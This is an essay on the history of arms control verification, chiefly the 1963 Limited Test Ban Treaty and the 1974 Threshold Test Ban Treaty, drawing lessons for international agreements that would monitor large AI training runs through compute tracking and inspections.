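# Agreements That Start With Weak Verification and Strengthen It Later: The Arms Control Record and AI

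## What verification is and how an agreement can start with little of it

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit or give up weapons or military activities. States have often signed them before they could reliably tell whether the other side was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972 with no right to visit each other's bases, and they did not agree to inspections of missile sites on each other's soil until 1987. The 1972 ban on biological weapons still has no standing inspection system.

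Researchers now study similar agreements for artificial intelligence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as its test case a deal in which the United States and China would declare every very large training run (the long computation that produces a model) in advance and let monitors watch it. States may refuse such restraint if they cannot trust a rival to match it, since one-sided restraint could leave them behind (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Yet Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that the vast majority of the verification methods they survey need years of research first, although physical inspection of data centres can often replace them. Should states sign an AI agreement that they cannot yet verify well if they also promise to verify it better later?

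Most proposals work through compute, meaning the hardware and the number of operations used to train or run a model. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a supply chain with very few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that this makes it feasible to track the chips from the factory onward. Rules can then apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation that serves as a rough and temporary proxy for how dangerous a model might be.

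### The vocabulary of checking

Verification is the process of judging whether a party is keeping an agreement. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, divides it into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. The treaty language defines what is allowed. Monitoring gathers evidence through satellites, sensors, declarations or visits, and analysts interpret it. Evaluation is the political step, in which leaders decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation. Resolution is the government's response. Serge Sur, in the introduction to UNIDIR (1992), a volume from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats the response as a consequence of verification rather than part of it. Sur's narrower definition is more useful, because a government can have excellent evidence of cheating and no good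 way to respond.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors, which it operates from outside the other party's territory. The phrase entered US–Soviet agreements with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. According to *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), none of the treaties that had used the phrase by then defined it. American officials preferred to leave it undefined because an incomplete list might have left the unlisted systems without legal protection.

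An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on a party's territory. Inspections require that party's consent, whereas a state already has its satellites when it signs an agreement and would fly them without one. This difference matters a great deal for agreements that start with weak verification.

After signing a treaty, countries must ratify it, or formally approve it, which usually requires a vote in a national legislature. The treaty becomes fully binding only when it then enters into force. The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, on April 8, 2010. The US Senate consented on December 22, the Russian parliament approved it in late January 2011, and it entered into force on February 5.

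Verification provisions can take more than a decade to come into effect. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. In 1985, SIPRI noted that important verification provisions still could not take effect because the Senate had not consented to the treaty. President Reagan had meanwhile promised to respect the limit as long as the Soviet Union did. So the limit shaped conduct for years before all of its monitoring was in effect.

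### When a chance of detection is enough

A government might accept a treaty knowing that some cheating could go undetected. The usual explanation is that monitoring only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, which it can do without catching every violation.

The bet has a simple form. Let *p* be the chance of detection as the would-be violator sees it, *C* everything it would lose on detection, and *G* what it would gain by cheating. Cheating does not pay when

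p × C > G.

To deter cheating with a 30 percent chance of detection, the loss from being caught has to be more than 3.3 times the gain from cheating. A state that raises the chance to 60 percent can deter cheating with half that loss.

Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, saw early that the debate focused on *p* and neglected *C*. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who did not also fear that the consequences would outweigh the gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews this argument. The most natural response to cheating is to restore the military balance that it upset, but this only takes away the violator's gain. In the terms above, *C* then equals *G*, and *p* × *G* is smaller than *G* unless detection is certain. Iklé summarized the cheater's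 position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". At a 30 percent chance of detection, the penalty on top of the lost gain would have to exceed about 2.3 times that gain. He thought the injured states would have to show beforehand that they were ready to spend more on defence and to risk a sharper arms race.

By the same inequality, weak monitoring is sometimes enough when the gain from cheating is small. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia promised to cut their deployed warheads, had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it, because it only recorded reductions that both had already announced. That made it an easy case, and we can learn little from it about a technology in which both sides badly want to be ahead. Concealment also reduces the gain from cheating. Woolf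 observes that hidden facilities cost money and that a military may have less confidence in a weapon it had to develop in secret.

Repetition helps the monitors too. Suppose they have a 30 percent chance of catching any single violation. They miss one with probability 0.7, and they miss five in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The chance that they catch at least one of the five is therefore

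1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

The chance of detecting at least one violation is 51 percent if there are two violations and 97 percent if there are ten. Sensors that often miss a single event can therefore still work fairly well against a state that needs a series of secret tests.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions, and the one most likely to fail is that each violation has an independent chance of being detected. If a state hides all five tests by the same method, and that method defeats the sensors the first time, it will probably defeat them again. In the extreme case, where the monitors detect either all five tests or none, the chance of catching the state is still 30 percent. A competent violator will also look for the route that monitors watch least, so the average chance of detection across all routes overstates how likely the system is to catch one.

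AI brings a further difficulty, because a violator may need only one violation. A large training run lasts for weeks or months and can be checked repeatedly, but those checks are hardly independent if the whole cluster of chips is in a building nobody knows about. Daley adds that a regime which discovers a forbidden run only after someone has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. The chance of detection, *p*, may also change. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, and may fail below that size. If dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, *p* falls unless monitoring improves.

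The arithmetic of detection assumes that a state caught cheating will be penalized. Many American critics of the treaties of the 1970s and 1980s believed that Washington would do nothing even if it caught Moscow cheating, because it lacked either the military means or the will. The problem is worse in treaties with many members. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach of its nuclear obligations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's, since neither group felt much threatened. If nobody will act, *C* is close to zero and no value of *p* makes up for it. The AI literature has so far been mostly about *p*. Scher and Thiergart leave penalties outside their scope, as do Koopmanschap and Barten.

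### How much is adequate

States accept imperfect detection because perfect detection is unavailable and stricter verification has drawbacks. Inspectors who can confirm that a site is free of violations can also learn how it works, which may help their government in a later crisis. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check of an honest party carries a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, twenty independent checks will produce at least one with a probability of about 64 percent. According to SIPRI, verification should both deter cheating and build confidence, but a system designed to catch every violation produces many ambiguities and suspicions, which erode that confidence.

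Governments therefore settle for some standard short of certainty. During the US–Soviet missile talks of the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It argued that even militarily insignificant violations did political damage if Moscow seemed to break treaties at will, and it asked for "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, a negotiator for Reagan, defined this as detection early enough to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*). In practice, Woolf finds, the two standards were much alike when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

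Nitze's test does not require punishment, a gap Iklé would have spotted. Denying a violator the benefit of cheating restores the balance and protects the honest party, but it does not punish the violator. Denial alone deters cheating only when detection is so nearly certain that the trouble of hiding a violation outweighs the slim chance of success.

Whether verification is adequate is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that no seismologist had calculated either figure. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. According to *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article in *Science*, even extensive networks of seismic stations inside a country cannot ensure the identification of every underground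 explosion, so the acceptable level of risk has to be a political and military judgement.

That judgement can change without any new evidence. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all rated Soviet compliance with the missile agreements of the 1970s as excellent. SIPRI recorded that the Reagan administration emphatically rejected those agreements on the basis of the same evidence. The parties to an AI agreement would have to make the same kind of judgement about how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to find, with what probability, and how fast.

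### Three routes from weak to strong monitoring

Parties to an agreement that starts with little monitoring can add more through a new treaty, a later protocol, or a schedule or clause in the original text. Adding verification arrangements later is an old practice; Sur, writing for UNIDIR in 1992, already called it "not new".

Countries can strengthen verification by negotiating a new treaty, with its own rules, to replace or follow the old one. US–Soviet missile control relied on satellites alone in 1972. The 1979 treaty added a simple exchange of data, and the treaties of 1987 and 1991 added inspectors. Each step required a new negotiation and a new ratification, and either could fail. The United States, for example, never ratified the 1979 treaty.

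A protocol is a legal text attached to a treaty, and a later one can rewrite the verification rules without changing the basic obligation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion on peaceful nuclear explosions date from the 1970s. The Senate consented to them unanimously on September 25, 1990, after negotiators had finished extensive new verification protocols, as van der Vink and Paine recount. That work centred on better estimates of yield, the energy an explosion releases. The parties did not have to reopen the yield limit, but they did have to agree to the new monitoring, which neither was obliged to accept.

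The remaining route is to write the later stages into the agreement at the start. Under the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which Bernard Baruch presented, control would come into effect in successive steps while a new international authority was being organised. Setting the schedule early also moves arguments over the order of the steps into the first negotiation, as happened with this plan. According to SIPRI, the first important disarmament dispute between Washington and Moscow was more about how the control measures would relate to the elimination of nuclear weapons than about how much inspection there should be.

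Parties can schedule the use of verification methods that already exist. If a method does not exist yet, they can only write an adoption clause, which commits them to consider, negotiate or accept the method once it is ready, and these are very different duties. An AI agreement could schedule data centre inspections straight away, since Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips immediately. Negotiators today could write only an adoption clause for the tamper-resistant devices that might one day sit beside each chip and confirm what it is computing.

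## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on August 5, 1963, after trying for almost five years to ban all tests. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. The treaty set up no verification system for the tests it banned, and each side relied on sensors it already had or was building.

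Fallout had made testing a public issue. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and a crew member died. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) is a history of the technical disputes over a comprehensive ban. It recounts that the Soviet Union at first wanted to stop testing and set up controls later. The Soviets argued that inspections without a prior commitment would only help American spies. The United States wanted the controls first because it thought a closed society could test in secret.

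### The control system of 1958

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They agreed fairly easily about explosions in the air and the oceans. Underground explosions were harder, because instruments at a distance can detect a deep one only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts also had very little data, since only one fully contained underground nuclear test had taken place, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada in 1957.

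Their method relied on which way the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first wave lifts the ground at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake the ground drops first at some stations. The experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations, but weaker explosions give clear readings only at short range, so identifying them required more stations. American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton events worldwide would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, which it expected to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, mentions about 30 specialists per post, so the land posts alone would have needed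 about 5,000.

Inspectors would have to investigate events that the network could not identify. Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year at five kilotons and above, and American experts expected about 100. The conference did not settle who would staff the posts or whether a suspected state could veto an inspection.

### New data, some of it wrong

Treaty negotiations opened on October 31, 1958. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that new underground tests in Nevada had undermined the Geneva findings. The proposed network would identify 90 percent of seismic events only if they were equivalent to about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. American scientists also pointed out that a state could muffle the seismic signal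 by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling.

Romney's estimate was badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at roughly zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated how weak a signal a network could pick up. The formula he apparently used to relate seismic magnitude *m* to yield *Y*, in kilotons, was also off:

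m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y.

This puts a magnitude of 4.75 at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put the same magnitude at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, because rock differs in how well it transmits seismic energy. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, that the Soviets had rightly challenged the American earthquake figures. The Air Force work behind the figures was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

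Some of the doubts were justified, however. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion called Gnome, 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismic readings put it about 130 kilometres deep, which would have classed it as an earthquake. The estimated location was also so far off that the real site lay outside the 200 square kilometres inspectors could have searched under a Soviet proposal.

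### Banning what monitors could see

The United States responded to these doubts by proposing smaller bans. In April 1959 President Eisenhower offered to prohibit only "policeable tests", meaning those in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused.

In February 1960 the United States proposed a phased agreement that would ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space as far out as instruments could detect them, along with underground tests above magnitude 4.75. Joint research would then lower the underground threshold. In March the Soviet Union accepted most of this, provided that both sides also suspended smaller tests during the research. Eisenhower agreed that a suspension could begin once they had signed a treaty with an inspection quota. The leaders planned to settle the quota and the length of the suspension at a summit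 in Paris in May, but on May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

The proposed limit on the seismic magnitude of tests was probably the closest the parties came to a treaty that provided for stronger monitoring later. A single magnitude limit would have held Soviet tests to about a quarter of the yield it allowed in Nevada, though nobody had measured this difference yet. Converting seismic signals into yields caused trouble again after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a 150-kiloton limit in 1974.

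Both sides resumed testing in September 1961. In August 1962, the United States and Britain offered a choice between a full ban with inspections and a partial ban that exempted underground tests and had no control system. The Soviet Union rejected the full ban because it required inspections and the partial ban because it allowed underground testing to continue.

### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over a full ban came to centre on how many times a year inspectors could visit the Soviet Union. The United States first proposed about 20 visits, enough to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.75. Seismologists estimated the number of these events, and officials chose what share to inspect.

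By August 1962 better data had cut the estimate to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year above that magnitude. A fifth of those would be two or three, the same number Khrushchev offered that December. But by then the United States also wanted to ban smaller underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. It asked for 8 to 10 inspections and came down to seven in early 1963. Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five.

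The Soviet figure was just as political. Soviet negotiators had insisted since 1959 that political considerations should decide the number of inspections. They offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three in December 1962. Khrushchev said he had understood from Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, that this would be enough. Dean denied it, and in the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, he recalled that it was the Soviet deputy foreign minister who had asked about two or three. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes five as the compromise that some participants expected. Apparently neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his influence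 with his colleagues to get them to agree to three.

With 15 ambiguous events, three random inspections would cover one in five and seven would cover almost half. The additional inspections would meaningfully improve deterrence if an inspection usually exposed a test. Scoville doubted that exposing one would be easy. Inspectors would have to search for fresh tunnels or signs of supply work, and might then have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The two sides had not agreed on how inspectors would do any of this. Moscow would also accept only three unmanned seismic stations on its territory, while Washington wanted at least seven.

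Espionage was also a real concern. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections and accepted a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and finished the text in ten days, working from the Western draft of the previous August.

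### Five articles and no inspectors

The treaty has five short articles. Article I contains the ban, and the others cover amendments, signature and ratification, duration and withdrawal, and the official languages. No article creates a monitoring body or a complaints procedure, requires a party to share data, or gives anyone a right to inspect. In the preamble, the parties promise to continue negotiating towards an end to all tests, but they set no date.

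Article I has one rule about underground tests, which prohibits any that cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the testing state (quoted in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). The drafters wanted to stop a state from covering a surface explosion with a little earth and calling it underground. The rule also suited outside monitoring, because any breach puts debris where other countries can collect it.

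Both sides could detect atmospheric tests by recording pressure waves and radio pulses and by collecting debris. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once. Aircraft could collect debris within days and help to establish when and where a test had taken place. Scoville thought the Soviet Union probably kept its acoustic, seismic, radio and debris-collecting instruments at the same stations. Hydrophones could pick up even small explosions under the oceans from as far as 10,000 kilometres away. Lakes and other inland waters were harder to monitor.

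The treaty's verification was weakest in space. An American panel warned in 1962 that tests there would be difficult to detect. Soviet scientists had pressed since 1958 for satellites carrying gamma-ray and neutron detectors, and the United States was developing such satellites under Project Vela, its research programme on test detection. It launched the first pair in October 1963, about two months after signing the treaty. The parties therefore banned tests in space before they could monitor them well, and the United States soon improved its monitoring without needing Soviet permission.

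Vela also paid for much of the seismology that the negotiators had lacked. Before 1960, the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. The panel whose advice led to Vela proposed about $18 million a year, and Richards and Zavales report that the government did spend about that much. Vela included a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, made better monitoring one of their four conditions for supporting the treaty, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19.

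### Fallout, underground tests and venting

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere and fallout declined, which Burr and Montford consider a major public health success. France and China refused to sign. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, and China carried out 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980.

Testing continued underground. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week. They conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development.

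Some of these explosions vented radioactive material to the surface. If it crossed a border, the test broke Article I. In the first public case, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced on January 19, 1965, that it had detected venting from a Soviet test four days earlier. The Soviet government was meanwhile complaining about an American experiment in which engineers had deliberately destroyed a reactor. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, remarked that both events "may have been accidents", according to source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

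After that, the two governments handled most complaints in confidential notes. In January 1975 Washington protested about debris from two Soviet tests. The State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State to the Embassy* reproduces the note, which mentions 17 earlier cases. Moscow replied that it was taking the necessary measures. That June an American official told a Soviet diplomat that this was not enough. The State Department's *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, classified "secret," records this oral complaint.

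In December 1975 the United States called further venting "inconsistent with the provisions" of the treaty but avoided directly accusing the Soviet Union of a violation. The Soviet reply, in the State Department's *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, denied any breach and said that Soviet monitors had more than once found debris from American tests outside the United States, most recently from two explosions in early 1976.

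These records contain no agreement to keep quiet, and the secrecy was far from complete. The American Baneberry test vented in December 1970 and received wide publicity. Canada reported debris that had probably come from it, but Keeny told the head of the US arms control agency that the Canadians did not intend to protest formally or treat it as a violation (*Venting from AEC Nuclear Test of December 18, 1970 (BANEBERRY)*). The United States suspended tests in Nevada while it investigated. In 1987 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, but Papers Past's *Soviet N-test attacked*, a newspaper report from that March, records that officials would not give details of the fallout because that would reveal how they had collected the evidence.

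In the deterrence formula, the probability of detection, *p*, was fairly high for venting, but the penalty, *C*, was close to zero. Sensors repeatedly detected debris, and the usual penalty was a diplomatic note. Both governments wanted to keep testing underground, and both had vented debris from their own tests, which probably explains much of their restraint in responding.

### Did the partial ban delay a full one?

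The partial ban may have secured everything the parties could check and accept in 1963. Five years of talks had failed to produce an inspection quota, and Khrushchev had just withdrawn his offer. Richards and Zavales think even an agreed quota would not have won enough support in Congress for a full ban. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, pointed out in 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

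The alternative view is that the treaty dealt with the fallout and so removed the public pressure for a full ban. Fallout had been the first argument for stopping tests, and rising radioactivity in 1962 increased American support for an atmospheric ban in particular. Some early advocates of a partial ban also wanted to keep testing. Edward Teller, the physicist who led the Livermore weapons laboratory, sought a way to exempt underground tests as early as September 1958. Within months John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until verification improved.

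Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor a full test ban as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. They could do this without the worldwide control network proposed in 1958, which was never built. Yet states did not conclude a comprehensive treaty, with its own global network, until 1996. This delay is the strongest evidence that poor monitoring was not the only obstacle.

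The loss of public pressure can explain only part of that delay. Even at its height in 1962 and early 1963, the pressure had not moved either leader to propose five inspections. Dobrynin suggested extending the ban to underground tests in October 1964, but the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964) shows both sides repeating their old positions on verification. When American officials reviewed their position that December, the Joint Chiefs objected to relying on "prospective" developments, according to a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA).

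The Chiefs' other conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty probably did more to keep the ban partial than any loss of public interest. They had asked for an extensive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and Kennedy had agreed. By the time seismologists could monitor a full ban to the standard of 1963, the American military had a large and continuing programme of underground tests, which a full ban would have ended.

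## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 to 1990

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limits underground nuclear weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Moscow on July 3, 1974. Both countries observed the limit from 1976, but the treaty entered into force only on December 11, 1990. Before it did, they replaced a short exchange of data with detailed rules that let each side measure the other's explosions at the test site. Supporters of phased agreements hope that states will add strong monitoring in this way to a limit they already keep. In this case, that took sixteen years from signature, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last test by the time the treaty entered into force.

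### Why 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about how to verify a complete test ban. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a White House fact sheet, gives the American view. The United States had spent more than $300 million in a decade on telling explosions from earthquakes, but it still wanted some on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. A high yield limit avoided this problem because seismic stations all over the world can detect and identify a 150-kiloton explosion. Monitors only had to determine how large it was.

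Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that neither leader could get his own government to agree on a missile treaty in time for the summit, so both were eager for a quick agreement on testing. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a recollection from the Soviet side, negotiators drafted the text in about three weeks and printed it on special treaty paper with a blank space for the yield limit. The Soviet weapons ministry and the Ministry of Defence wanted to keep some very large tests, including one or two above a megaton.

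Fred Iklé, then head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing below 150, so Kissinger raised the offer to 150 overnight. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The 150-kiloton limit disrupted the American weapons programme least. It also removed a Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had apparently tested up to about three megatons at a remote Arctic site.

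Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), the parties would check compliance by national technical means. They promised not to interfere with each other's sensors, to answer questions, and to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground tests. The limit would apply only from March 31, 1976. This left time to negotiate a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals, which use essentially the same devices as weapons.

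It also left almost two years for large tests, which both countries used to try out new warheads. The American tests had yields of about two to seven times the coming limit. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied enough data for the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles. Each side assumed the other had done the same. The gain from cheating, *G* in the deterrence formula, was therefore fairly small in the early years, and it shrank further as more accurate missiles reduced the need for large warheads.

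The companion treaty of May 1976 set the same limit for single peaceful explosions but allowed groups of them to total 1,500 kilotons. Distant seismometers register only the combined yield of a group. For group explosions, the Soviet Union accepted foreign observers on its soil for the first time in an arms control agreement. American observers could lower an instrument into each hole and measure the speed of the shock wave. The Soviet Union had accepted the principle of on-site yield measurement ten years before President Reagan demanded it for weapon tests.

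President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976. President Carter set them aside and pursued a complete ban, because he feared that opponents would use a ratification vote to attach conditions that blocked such a ban. Still, international law obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, and both governments said they were keeping to the limit. Over the next 14 years the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

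### From ground motion to kilotons

To estimate a yield, seismologists first measure the P wave, the compression wave that usually reaches a station first. They take its largest amplitude, correct for distance, convert the result to a logarithmic scale and average it over many stations. This gives the magnitude *M*. They then find the yield *q*, in kilotons, from

M = A + B log₁₀ q + site correction.

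The constants *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield. The United States derived its constants from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and it kept the exact values secret.

The site correction accounts for differences in the rock. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic wave. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is colder and transmits the wave well, so the same explosion produces a larger signal there. Anyone who applies the Nevada formula without a correction will overestimate Soviet yields.

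American scientists had known about this problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island and announced a yield of 80 kilotons. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the announced yield.

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the centre's yield estimates needed a correction for the test site. But the panel recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

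On a logarithmic scale, half a correction leaves a large error. Leaving out the correction altogether multiplies the estimated yield by

10^(correction / B),

and applying half of it leaves an error equal to the square root of that factor. If the fourfold difference between Nevada and the main Soviet site held for large explosions as well as small ones, half the correction would still double every estimate, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would read as 300.

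### What a factor of 2 means

Yield estimates vary even when the site correction is right. American officials described the accuracy of their estimates as a "factor of 2". This means that if a country set off many explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190.

The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this adequate. They reasoned that monitors would notice a sustained programme of tests above the limit, and that a single violation they missed would bring little military benefit. They were accepting more uncertainty than the phrase later implied, because in 1974 it referred to a 90 percent range, and the 95 percent equivalent is a factor of about 2.5.

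In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have a yield of up to 300. The department argued that the United States could not stop the Soviets from conducting such tests, at least occasionally. Van der Vink and Paine point out that this argument mistakes the range of uncertainty for a range in which a country can safely cheat. A country that cheats cannot control whether the estimate of its test will be too low or too high. The chance that a 300-kiloton explosion will be estimated at 150 or less is under 1 in 40, and an estimate of 600 or more is just as likely.

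A smaller violation is harder to detect, but repeating it makes detection more likely. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton explosion has about a 20 percent chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. The chance that three in a row would all be measured that low is below 1 percent.

Seismologists could also reduce the scatter by using more of the signal. Besides P waves, an explosion produces Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface, and Lg waves, which the upper crust traps and guides over long distances. Each kind gives its own estimate of the yield. If the errors are independent, averaging *Z* estimates on the logarithmic scale divides their spread by the square root of *Z*. When each method has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is

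F = exp(ln K / √Z).

With *K* = 2, this gives an uncertainty factor of 2.0 for one method, 1.6 for two and 1.5 for three. The same rule applies to repeated tests. If a country carries out ten tests of 200 kilotons and monitors measure each by a single method, the uncertainty factor of the average is about 1.25. The 95 percent range runs from about 160 to 250 kilotons, which excludes the legal limit.

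Averaging reduces the scatter among estimates but does not remove an error they all share, such as a wrong site correction. The American government also never formally adopted the combined method, so officials kept quoting an uncertainty of a factor of 2 after seismologists could do better.

### Calibration data that waited for ratification

Calibration was the obvious way to find the right correction. If the Soviet Union disclosed the true yield of an explosion that foreign stations had recorded, seismologists could work out the correction for that site directly. The 1974 negotiators had planned for this. Under the original *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, each side would describe the rock at its sites and report the yield, time, depth and location of two tests from every geologically distinct area. Those tests had to be as close to 150 kilotons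 as possible and no smaller than 15 kilotons.

However, the parties had to exchange these data only when they exchanged instruments of ratification. Senators hesitated to approve the treaty partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, but without ratification the United States had no right to the data that would have improved its measurements. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

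The drafters had left a way out of this circle, since the protocol also mentions that each party should have a chance to study the data before the formal exchange. A government that badly wanted the data could have pressed for it in the 1970s. The parties did exchange data in 1988, two years before ratification.

Early ratification would not have removed every doubt, because nothing in the 1974 text let the United States check a reported yield. If the Soviets had described a 200-kiloton explosion as 150, American seismologists would have judged every later 200-kiloton test legal. The Ford administration planned to compare the Soviet figures with other information, but President Reagan called the planned exchange "inadequate, and unverifiable" in a message to the Senate (Reagan Library, 1987).

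### The charge of a "likely" violation

Reagan publicly told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the testing limit (Reagan Library, 1984). In February 1985, the White House confirmed the finding in a secret directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), but acknowledged "ambiguities in the pattern of Soviet testing".

The evidence of Soviet violations was weak. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. Both countries often tested close to the limit, so some estimates above it were to be expected, since about half of all explosions at exactly 150 kilotons will be estimated as slightly larger.

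David Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that a committee of six American agencies split evenly that year over whether a violation was probable. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think so, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary's office did. The dispute was mainly about the site correction, and Hafemeister considers the official value much too low. Reagan broke the tie in favour of charging a violation.

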